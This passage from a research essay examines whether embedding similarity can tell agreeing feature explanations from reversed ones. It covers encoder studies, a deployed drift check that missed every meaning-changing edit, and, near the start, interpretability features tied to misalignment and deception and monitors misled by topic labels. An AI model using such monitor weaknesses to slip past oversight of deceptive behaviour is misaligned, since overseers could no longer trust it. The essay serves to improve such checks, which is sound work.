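OpenAI's follow-up found a similar split. It looked at the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Restoring the top one, labelled "explanatory content", brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But turning down many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour, whereas the persona features could both cause and correct it. OpenAI therefore calls the persona features drivers of misalignment and the others protective. Correcting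 misalignment involves suppressing the drivers or restoring the protective features, so confusing the two would lead to the opposite intervention.

Labels that only describe a topic can also mislead a monitor. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that Gemma Scope features labeled as related to deception did not activate on obvious examples of lying. These features may detect discussions of deception but stay inactive when a model deceives, or their labels may be wrong.

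*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines deception features by their effect instead. It counts a response as deceptive if the model doesn't reveal a secret key. A feature qualifies if amplifying it makes a model withhold a key it would otherwise reveal, or if steering against it makes a model reveal a key it would otherwise withhold. The paper found 112 such features. This definition establishes how the features affect the response but not whether the model intends to deceive, because a model that openly declines to reveal the key also counts as deceptive.

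Input and output descriptions also diverge for features other than the "John" neuron. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features. They found that 41% were similar, 23% described complementary aspects, 23% differed in how abstract they were, and 13% had no clear relation. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war". To produce the output descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer both the tokens that a feature promotes most and those it suppresses most, and didn't distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. A description could therefore name something that the feature makes less likely.

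### Are reversals too rare to matter?

One possible objection is that most labels name topics, and a topic can't be reversed. None of the 20 labels in OpenAI's two lists of persona features specifies who does what to whom, and many are genres, such as "sad news" and "formal documentation". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, treats its labels as "brief interpretability anchors" and warns against reading them as definitive names. If one explainer writes "grief-filled notices" and another writes "obituaries", recognising the topic is enough to judge whether they agree.

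This is a good reason to tolerate a topic-level judge for browsing features or comparing explainers on average. But a judge with high overall accuracy can still be unsafe to use on claims about deception. Suppose that of 1,000 pairs of explanations, 600 agree, 380 differ in topic and 20 are reversals. A judge that mistakes all 20 reversals for agreement but gets every other pair right is still 98% accurate.

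AUROC would not reveal the problem either. Suppose the judge ranks every topic mismatch below every agreeing pair, but ranks every reversal above every agreeing pair, the worst possible result for reversals. Because 380 of the 400 disagreeing pairs are topic mismatches, its AUROC is still 380/400, or 0.95.

Safety researchers also don't look at a random sample of pairs. Explanations about deception or harm usually involve an agent, a motive or a judgement, so they have more parts that can be reversed than "sad news" does. If 50 of the 1,000 pairs are about these subjects and include 15 of the 20 reversals, the judge is wrong about 30% of the pairs safety researchers would care about most. These numbers are invented, and the sceptic would be right in practice if the real rate of reversals were one in a million.

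### How often do explainers reverse a claim?

Nobody seems to have measured which differences between explanations matter for safety. The closest figure comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which inspected 100 explanations of neurons that also fired on inputs outside the explanation. In at least six cases, those inputs included the opposite of the stated concept. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron fired about as strongly on big or major changes.

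The six in 100 figure doesn't measure how often explanations are reversed, because the sample contained only faulty explanations. Those six were also half right, since each named one of two opposites and the neuron fired on both. But such a neuron could easily produce a reversed pair of explanations if one explainer saw mostly small changes and another saw mostly big ones.

Other error studies don't count reversals separately:

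- Kim and colleagues remark that different explainers often contradict each other, but they give no rate. Their two categories for bad explanations cover missed surface patterns, such as shared word endings, and missed context, such as topic or tone. A reversed explanation may have missed neither.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviewed 100 explanations that a language-model judge had scored zero against reference labels. Only 27.7% were genuine errors by the explainer. In one case the feature fires on phrases like "not..." and "rather than...", and the reference label wrongly described it as technical terms.
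- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether a feature with a content label still fires when the same content appears in another language, script or wording. All the versions keep the original meaning, so a feature could pass even if its label stated that meaning backwards.

Some automatic checks would also miss a reversal. FADE's clarity score compares a neuron's activations on texts that fit an explanation with its activations on other texts, and equals $|2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$. Puri and colleagues used the absolute value so that the score would also count neurons that represent a concept by negative activations. As a result, a neuron that is always higher on refusals (AUROC of 1) and one that is always lower on them (AUROC of 0) both get a perfect score for the explanation "refusals".

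Some indirect evidence suggests that explainers may get polarity wrong. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that in 37–71% of cases, recent language models repeat the same answer when a question is negated, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Explaining a feature from examples is a different task, so this range isn't an estimate of how often explainers reverse a claim.

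Directly measuring how often explanations are reversed would require checking more features than people usually check by hand, which Kim and colleagues put at around a hundred per study. If 2% of explanations were reversed, a random sample of 100 would contain two on average, but about 13% of the time it would contain none ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). Even if a sample of 100 contained no reversals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

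## Why can a reversed sentence score closer than a paraphrase?

A reversal usually keeps most of a sentence's words, whereas a paraphrase replaces most of them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured this difference while auditing software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. Frias used token Jaccard, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A typical reversal had a Jaccard of about 0.72 with the original instruction, and a faithful rewrite had about 0.06. An encoder that is too sensitive to wording will therefore tend to score reversals too high and paraphrases too low.

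Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives an example. The original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The third sentence is the original with a negation added. Eight of the nine encoders in the example put the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. Five of them scored as follows:

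| Encoder | Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the negation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

### What encoders learn from pairs of texts

Most encoders start from a pretrained language model, which produces one vector $x_j$ for each of the $n$ tokens in a text. A pooling step then reduces these to a single vector. The standard method, mean pooling, takes the average:

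$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

The main alternative is to keep only the last token's vector, as *PromptEmbedder* (2026) does. In a model that processes text from left to right, only this vector can depend on the whole text.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, describe a typical training recipe, which they used for a family of encoders called E5. They collected 1.3 billion pairs of texts that belong together on the web, such as questions with upvoted answers, titles with passages, and Reddit posts with comments, and kept the 270 million that looked most reliable. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs. For a query $q_i$, the matching passage is $p_i$, and the passages from all the other pairs serve as wrong answers. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

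$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}$$

The loss falls when the query moves closer to its own passage or further from the others. The temperature $\tau$ determines how much a given difference in cosine affects the loss.

Nearly all of the 32,767 wrong passages are about something else, so recognising the topic is usually enough to find the right one. A passage that contradicts the right one rarely appears in the same batch, so the model gets little training in telling the two apart. Some pairs probably train it to place opposing texts close together, because a Reddit comment that disagrees with a post still counts as its match.

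Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned E5 on three smaller labelled datasets, one of which uses sentences that contradict the query as wrong answers. This pushes some contradictory sentences apart, but they need not be one-word edits, such as replacing "refuses" with "grants". The training method has changed little since. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses the same kind of loss in three stages. The second adds difficult wrong answers taken from search rankings, and the third includes semantic similarity among its tasks.

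The usual benchmark for semantic similarity also gives higher scores to texts that share a topic. Cao explains that its raters used a scale on which 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic but aren't equivalent, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" could reasonably get 0.6 on this scale. An encoder that scores them well above a pair on different topics is therefore consistent with the benchmark, even though the two sentences contradict each other.

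### A toy model with ten words

A simple model shows how much similarity word overlap alone can produce. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each word has a vector of length 1, and all ten vectors are perpendicular to each other. The sentence vector $s$ is their sum. (Averaging would give the same cosines.) The dot product of $s$ with itself is 10, so its length is $\sqrt{10}$.

Adding "not" adds an eleventh perpendicular vector. The dot product with the original is still 10, but the new sentence has length $\sqrt{11}$:

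$$\cos = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{11}} = \sqrt{\frac{10}{11}} \approx 0.95$$

When a sentence's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, swapping the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on) doesn't change the embedding, because a sum doesn't depend on order. "The assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" therefore have the same vector and a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

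If the paraphrase replaces every word with a synonym whose cosine with the original word is 0.8, and all other pairs stay perpendicular, each of the ten words contributes 0.8 to the dot product. The length is still $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is $8/10 = 0.8$.

| Change to the sentence | Same claim? | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap agent and patient | No | 1 |
| Add "not" | No | 0.95 |
| Replace one word with a perpendicular one | Usually not | 0.90 |
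| Replace every word with a synonym | Yes | 0.80 |

The only rewording that preserves the claim scores lowest. Each synonym lowers the score by 0.02, so a paraphrase that replaces just three of the ten words gets 0.94, which is already below the negation. For a paraphrase that replaces all ten words to score above the negation, each synonym would need a similarity above 0.95.

Sentence length also matters. Adding "not" to a sentence of $n$ words gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which is 0.87 for three words and 0.99 for forty. If real encoders behave similarly, a negation will be harder to detect in a long, detailed explanation than in a terse label. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants. With the SONAR encoder, versions with and without "very well" had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

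### What the toy model leaves out

The toy example adds up fixed word vectors, but each layer of a real encoder mixes information between tokens and takes account of their positions before pooling, so a swap normally gets a cosine below 1. Encoders can also learn that differently worded phrases mean the same thing, which would raise a paraphrase's score well above the toy's 0.8.

Averaging may also lose less than the toy example suggests. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) studied how often two texts have similar averages even though their token vectors are spread out differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst such loss, the language model BERT averaged 0.396 over random pairs of Wikipedia texts. GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT on pairs of texts, averaged 0.018. Its token vectors cluster tightly around their mean, so the mean represents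 them well. But random Wikipedia texts rarely contradict each other, and tight clustering doesn't help if swapping roles in a sentence barely moves the cluster.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested such swaps in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They compared 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" with their passive forms ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and with versions that swap the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). In four language models, unlike in human judgements, similarity depended on whether the grammar matched and not on who saved whom. The same pattern appeared when they averaged the token vectors. However, these models lacked the extra training on pairs that sentence encoders get, so a good sentence encoder might do better.

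Frias provides the best evidence that the toy underestimates encoders. When reversals and restatements had the same word overlap with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the encoders did respond to meaning, and much of their apparent insensitivity to it came from comparing reversals that share many words with the original to paraphrases that share few. But that unequal overlap is realistic, since people and language models seldom match word overlap when they write two explanations.

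### Why 0.85 can be a low score

Some encoders give every pair of texts a high cosine. E5-large's scores usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, according to its Hugging Face page. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion post about an E5 model, GiliGold reported a cosine of 0.76 between "how are you feeling?" and a sentence about being born in Germany in 1933, 0.85 between the words "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 between a random string of letters and the word "here".

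The cause is the low temperature. One of E5's developers explained in the thread *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* that E5 uses 0.01, while a popular software library for training encoders uses 0.05 by default. The InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between cosines, so raising them all by the same amount would leave it unchanged. At a low temperature, small differences are enough to make the loss low. If all 32,767 wrong passages have the same cosine with the query, the right passage's cosine must be about 0.75 higher for the fraction inside the logarithm to reach 99% at a temperature of 0.05, but only about 0.15 higher at 0.01. The encoder can therefore reach a low loss without giving unrelated texts low scores.

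A cosine of 0.85 is hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated pairs. If $b$ is the average cosine of such pairs, one simple correction is

$$c' = \frac{c - b}{1 - b}$$

which gives 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for identical texts. With a baseline of 0.75, a cosine of 0.85 becomes 0.4. With a baseline of 0.2, it becomes 0.81. For feature explanations, the natural baseline is the average cosine between explanations of different, randomly chosen features. Without one, the AdaCS averages of 0.85 to 0.88 that Lee and colleagues obtained don't show how close the new explanations were to the old ones. A threshold like DECODE's likewise has to be set again for each encoder.

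The narrow range doesn't cause a reversal to outrank a paraphrase, because the correction above never changes the order of two scores. The correction therefore has no effect on AUROC.

### Is the information absent or unread?

If a sentence and its reversal have a cosine near 1, their vectors may lack the information that distinguishes them, in which case no calculation on the vectors can recover it. Or the vectors may contain that information in a form that barely affects the cosine. In the toy model, swapping the roles loses the information because it produces exactly the same vector. Adding "not" keeps the information because it adds the full vector for "not" to the sum. The dot product of that vector with the sentence vector is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, so it detects the negation perfectly even though the cosine between the original and negated sentences is 0.95.

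Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked for this kind of unread negation in CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. They subtracted the text embedding of an object from the embedding of its negation ("not" plus the object) and compared the differences across objects:

- The differences point in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between objects. Random directions would average about 0.
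- Their average length is 31% of the length of an embedding. For vectors of equal length, this implies a cosine of about $1 - 0.31^2/2 \approx 0.95$ between an object and its negation, close to the toy's value by coincidence.
- Ranking images by this difference alone puts an image without the object above one with it 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes negation but that its ordinary similarity score barely reflects it. The queries "a X" and "no X" rank images in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94), and for "no X", an image without the object scores higher than one with it only 11% of the time. When the researchers amplified the part of the embedding that the object doesn't account for, the score for negation rose from 12% to 66%.

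That conclusion is weaker for some wordings of negation. The amplified part ranked images correctly 65% of the time for "not a X" but only 53% for "no X", barely above chance. For "neither A nor B", it ranked images containing the objects higher, so amplifying it couldn't help.

The numbers don't transfer to sentence encoders, because CLIP learned from images and captions, and the test compared images with short phrases about everyday objects. The test also didn't cover who does what to whom. Negation may still have its own direction in sentence encoders, too small to change the ranking.

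Cao found more direct evidence in sentence encoders. The method leaves the encoder unchanged and gives each dimension of its embeddings a fixed weight, larger if the dimension tends to separate paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 1,000 examples raised average accuracy for eight encoders from 59% to 75% on a benchmark where the task is to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates with negations and antonyms. Since the embeddings were the same, the information behind this gain must already have been in them. But weights learned from simple negations added only about two points on this harder benchmark, so the information isn't equally easy to extract in every case.

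A judge also has to identify what a negation applies to, not just detect that the sentence contains one. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested text embeddings from two audio-language models, which match sounds with descriptions. In one of them, WAVE-7B, descriptions that differed only in which sound was negated had a cosine similarity of 0.90. The embedding represented which sounds the text mentioned much more clearly than which one was missing.

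How much information cosine similarity misses depends on the kind of information. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use a chatbot's internal activations to identify which of 30 personas it was playing. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns its own weight for each dimension, reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97 in three models, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for a method based on cosine similarity. For the sentiment of single sentences, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.09. Feature explanations are closer in length to those single sentences, so we can't assume that cosine similarity misses much information in them.

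Sentence embeddings seem more likely to lack information about who did what to whom than to underweight it. Denning and colleagues found little evidence that any subset of the models' hidden units represented this information, although some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did track it. If sentence encoders are similar, reweighting their dimensions could help with negation but would do little to separate "the assistant deceives the user" from "the user deceives the assistant".

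## How badly do embedding models miss these differences?

How badly embedding models do depends heavily on which sentences a test compares. Nearly every encoder does badly when the test compares one-word reversals with free paraphrases, sometimes getting every pair wrong. If the reversals and paraphrases share equally many words with the original, some encoders do fairly well and others do no better than chance.

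### Negations that score above paraphrases

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021; journal version 2019) trained six kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million research articles. They compared 11 sentence pairs that experts had rated as highly similar with 13 negated pairs and 7 pairs that differ by an antonym. All six models gave the contradictory pairs a higher average cosine similarity than the similar pairs. For a model called PV-DBOW, the averages were 0.57 for similar pairs, 0.94 for negations and 0.96 for antonyms. For one fastText model, the average for similar pairs was less than 0.01 below the average for negations.

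These models did fairly well in general. The best one had a correlation of 0.82 with expert ratings on a benchmark of 100 pairs. But Blagec and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance on the sets of contradictions because they were so small, and all six models are older than today's encoders.

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tested all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the two encoders that Oikarinen and Weng used to grade neuron labels. They measured how far the cosine with a reference sentence falls when someone damages a good translation of it. On their scale, swapping in an unrelated translation scored 0.98, while adding a negation scored 0.14, an antonym 0.07 and a changed number 0.01. The last three edits barely lower the cosine, but the test doesn't show that negated sentences score higher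 than paraphrases, because it never compares the two.

Anschütz and colleagues then trained the encoder further on a dataset with equal numbers of negations and paraphrases. Its score rose to 0.65 for negation and 0.24 for antonyms, but only to 0.02 for changed numbers. Its average score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1.

Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, automatically negated the first sentence in each pair, and tested whether encoders placed the original first sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about 52% of the time. For pairs rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer 77% of the time, ranging from 73% for e5-base-v2 to 84% for mxbai-embed-large-v1. The polar bear example is therefore worse than the typical case.

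None of these three studies controls for how many words each rewording changes. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) controlled for this by inserting one word each time, either "not" or an article such as "the". They measured how much the two distributions of cosines overlap, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). On short English sentences from the web, the overlap was 0.36 for LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, and 0.95 for an encoder based on MPNet.

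The result for MPNet looks suspicious. Inserting one article pushed some of its cosines close to −1, whereas Anschütz and colleagues found that an MPNet encoder hardly reacts to changes in such small words. The study also inserts words at random positions, so many of the sentences are ungrammatical and "not" doesn't always negate the claim. The study is better evidence that encoders differ than of how well any one of them handles negation.

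### Separating meaning from wording

Frias asked how much of the apparent failure comes from word overlap. The audit used two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. For each task, Frias paired ten original sentences with four variants each, in a 2×2 design. Each variant either keeps or reverses the decision, and its wording is either close to the original or distant from it.

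Take the instruction "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Variants for the four cells might be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same decision | "Withhold the study drug from each participant who reports chest tightness" | "Patients with a tight chest must not get the trial medication" |
| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Patients with a tight chest can keep taking the trial medication" |

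These variants are only illustrations. Frias matched the word overlap of the real variants without running any encoder, so the scores couldn't influence the choice of pairs.

People who write test sentences without such a design tend to produce only two kinds of pairs, those with similar wording but opposite decisions and those with different wording but the same decision. Frias simulated this naive test by comparing only those two kinds. The balanced test compares same and opposite decisions only among pairs with the same level of overlap in wording. As a control, Frias also checked whether cosine similarity distinguishes close from distant wording when the decision stays the same.

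The audit covered nine configurations of seven encoders, which makes 18 combinations of configuration and task:

| Comparison | Pairs per task | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive: close reversals against distant agreements | 20 | 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Balanced: same against opposite decision at equal overlap | 40 | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Control: close against distant wording, same decision | 40 | 0.975 to 1.000 |

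An AUROC of 0.000, with every reversal above every faithful paraphrase, is very unlikely to be luck. With ten pairs on each side, random scores would produce perfect separation in one direction or the other about once in 92,000 attempts:

$$\frac{2}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{2}{184{,}756} \approx 0.00001$$

Each reversal shares its original with one of the agreements, so Frias prefers a stricter calculation that accounts for this pairing. That calculation gives about one in 500.

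The balanced figures come from the same encoders, so the embeddings must carry some information about the decision despite the zeros. Frias suggests that this artefact may explain the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation. In the control, every configuration detects a change of wording almost perfectly, and much more reliably than a change of meaning.

The encoders also differ a lot. Frias tested how well they separate full reversals from paraphrases that share equally many words with the original (a Jaccard of about 0.72). The encoder bge had an AUROC of 0.90 on hypotheses and 0.79 on instructions, and mxbai had 0.90 and 0.82. In the balanced test, the encoder that the audited software uses, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 shortened to 256 dimensions, scored 0.54 and 0.44, which is roughly chance. Restoring its full dimensions didn't help much.

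These numbers are imprecise because each cell has only ten pairs. The 95% interval for bge's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at matched high overlap were clearly better than chance. The pairs are hypotheses and short instructions about software and medicine rather than feature explanations, and a single annotator labelled them all. The broad contrast between the naive and balanced tests is reliable, but the ranking of individual encoders may not be.

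Even a good encoder needs a cutoff to give a yes-or-no answer. The best cutoff for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine, with a median of 0.26. Frias also tried five cutoffs that existing software uses, from 0.30 to 0.95, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reversals rejected and the share of faithful rewrites accepted. The median was 0.525, where chance is 0.5, and no encoder exceeded 0.700 at any of these cutoffs.

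The same confusion misled Frias during the audit. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and Frias briefly treated this as a headline result. A later review traced it to the unequal word overlap.

### A deployed check that approved everything

The software that Frias audited has a "drift guard", which raises an alarm if a rewritten instruction's cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One edit, with a cosine of 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug".

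The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so zero out of 56 on its own could just mean that the cutoff was too low. But moving the cutoff would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the best cutoff using the test data itself, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58.

The AUROC for each type of edit shows which changes are hardest to detect. Frias used one set of 26 edits and 5 faithful rewrites, and a held-out set of 30 edits and 10 faithful rewrites, which a separate session wrote without access to the first set or the code:

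| Type of edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The models did much worse on some other changes than on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings. A plausible reason is that weakening an obligation or changing a number often alters just one word and leaves the grammar intact, while deleting a constraint removes a whole phrase. However, each type has only a handful of examples, and the sets aren't matched for word overlap, so the low values again reflect both insensitivity to meaning and sensitivity to wording.

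*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) supports the result for quantities. It tested 13 embedding models on retrieval that depends on numerical details, and their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. On four-digit whole numbers, the models did no better than guessing. Feature explanations seldom contain exact numbers, so this result matters less for them than the one for obligations, where "rules the assistant must follow" and "rules the assistant should follow" are both plausible explanations.

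### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias then tried three repairs. First, Frias switched to mxbai, the encoder that had done best in the audit. Second, Frias gave a simple classifier both the cosine and the word overlap so it could correct for wording, fitted it on the 2×2 pairs, and predicted in advance that it would pass. Third, Frias replaced the cosine with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which processes two sentences together and predicts whether one implies or contradicts the other.

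| Repair | First set of edits | Held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch to mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Classifier using cosine and word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Chance is 0.5 in every row. The last two repairs look useful on the first set and close to worthless on the held-out one.

Frias traced the classifier's failure to the wording of the faithful rewrites. In the first set, their overlap with the originals ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, while the meaning-changing edits averaged about 0.65, so low overlap was a good sign that a rewrite was faithful. In the held-out set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and overlap was no longer a reliable sign. Testing on the first set alone would have given good reason to deploy the classifier.

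The evidence against the NLI model is weaker. Frias tested only one such model, and the 95% interval for its held-out score runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so it may be moderately useful. Still, the result shows that the model's score of 0.831 can't be trusted without a test on text written by someone else.

### Swapped roles, antonyms and negation

The audit doesn't report a separate result for swapping who does what to whom. The largest comparison that does is *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which tests encoders with translations. Each item has an English sentence, an altered version of it and a translation of the original. For example, the English sentences might be "The doctor believes the treatment works" and "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works", and the translation might be in Romansh. The encoder passes if it puts the translation closer to the original than to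 the altered version, so guessing gives 50%.

The alterations come from a method that Li, Michail and colleagues developed for English in *Sentence Smith* (2025). A parser turns the sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, a rule changes one part of the graph, and a generator turns the changed graph back into a sentence. The rule may add a negation, swap the agent and the patient, or substitute an antonym. An NLI model then discards altered sentences that still seem to mean the same as the original. Michail and colleagues checked 200 pairs by hand in each of their three datasets, and nearly all were valid.

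These are the results for seven of the 17 encoders on single sentences, averaged over 200 languages:

| Encoder | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 94.5% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| BGE-M3 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| LaBSE | 89.6% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.0% | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 87.1% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
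| Jina v5 text small | 79.7% | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 71.5% | 68.2% | 68.2% |

Most encoders detect negation more easily than the other changes, which is consistent with Frias's finding that other edits are harder. LaBSE is an exception and scores best here on swapped roles. It also beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is more than ten times as large. Replacing a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird", is about as hard to detect as a swap or an antonym.

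These scores are much better than Frias's naive results because the translation usually shares few words with either English sentence, so word overlap gives the altered sentence little advantage. But the correct answer in *ALEE* is the exact source of the translation, not a loose paraphrase. Judging explanations is harder because the model must rank a paraphrase above a reversal, even if the paraphrase uses quite different words.

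Some of the swaps may also be too easy. In one item, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies became one in which "the tide looks at" certain effects and a team makes dark matter darken. An encoder could reject that sentence without representing who did what. But the averages include languages that barely appeared in the encoders' training data, so the encoders would probably do better on English alone.

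Longer texts make the task harder, which agrees with the toy model's prediction. On a dataset of sentences and paragraphs, accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four encoders to treat negations, swapped roles and reversed spatial relations as wrong answers. The encoders became clearly better at separating negations and spatial reversals from the original, but the gain for swapped roles was less certain. All four got worse at searching unfamiliar collections of text, three of them by 8–9% and the fourth by 40%. These losses, like those that Anschütz and colleagues found, suggest a trade-off between recognising topics and detecting reversals.

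Ralev and colleagues argue that the trade-off is built into any method that reduces a sentence to one vector and compares vectors by cosine. Their argument implies only that some reversals can't be separated from paraphrases, so it is compatible with LaBSE's 90% on swapped roles. They also tested MaxSim, which matches tokens much as BERTScore does, and it gave reversed sentences nearly the same scores as identical ones. Keeping a vector for every token is therefore not enough if the score depends only on the best matches.

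Denning and colleagues got less encouraging results on swapped roles because they chose sentences more strictly. Either person in each event could plausibly be the agent, so the models couldn't rely on plausibility. "The assistant deceives the user" is also reversible, since a user can deceive an assistant. But nobody seems to have run this exact design on current sentence encoders.

### Little evidence on intent

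There is almost no direct evidence on whether embedding models can tell a lie from a mistake. The closest study, *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), uses "intent" to mean what a customer wants from a chatbot. An encoder should place "I want to order a pizza" closer to "I am really hungry", which hints at the same request, than to "I don't want to order pizza". Four encoders did this in only 2–4% of cases. When the hint was replaced with an explicit request of the same kind, such as "I need pizza", they succeeded in 19–24%.

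These numbers are dramatic, but the test has the same flaw as Frias's naive one, because the negation shares more wording with the original request than the hint does. When Zhang and colleagues measured distances from the hint instead, the encoders succeeded 67–71% of the time. Hints are also much looser than paraphrases, since a hungry person may want a recipe rather than a pizza. Requests like these also have little to do with whether someone said something false on purpose.

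*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained a classifier to identify a user's communicative intent from a small chatbot's internal activations, and it performed well above chance on phrasings it hadn't seen. This suggests that a language model can represent an intent that the wording doesn't state outright, but it doesn't show whether the cosine between two sentence embeddings responds to intent. The cosine between "misstates a fact by mistake" and "misstates a fact on purpose" is probably high, since they differ by only a short phrase, as in the other edits, but this is a guess.

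### Current encoders and feature explanations

Several of the encoders in Frias's audit come from families that Cao tested in 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them on general benchmarks. But a better rank doesn't guarantee better detection of reversals. In the comparison of 36 models in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B is the second-best dedicated encoder and Jina v5 text small is among the top ten models, yet both trail LaBSE in *ALEE*. SFR-Embedding-2_R ranks slightly above gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct but scored 59% on Cao's harder, three-choice benchmark, compared with 82% for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct.

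On this benchmark, Cao also tested two encoders that interpretability researchers have used on descriptions of neurons and features. All-mpnet-base-v2 scored 32%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. PRISM's encoder, gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, scored 55%. Neither Cao nor *ALEE* tested AdaV2, the encoder AdaCS uses, nor did Frias, who used only models that run locally.

None of these studies used feature explanations, so any error rate for feature explanations is an inference. Frias's naive result is probably too pessimistic for two explainers that work separately, because their contradictory explanations won't usually share 72% of their words. It is more relevant when a language model revises an existing explanation and changes one word. Separate explainers do share stock phrases such as "references to" and "text where", which could raise the cosine similarity of a pair whether or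 not the two explanations agree.

The balanced test is therefore a better starting point for separate explainers. If the results for Frias's sentences carry over to their explanations, the AUROC for telling agreement from reversal would be between 0.44 and 0.82, depending mostly on the encoder. Embedding similarity could be useless or moderately good as a judge, and only a test on actual explanations could narrow that range.

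## What have tests of interpretability metrics found?

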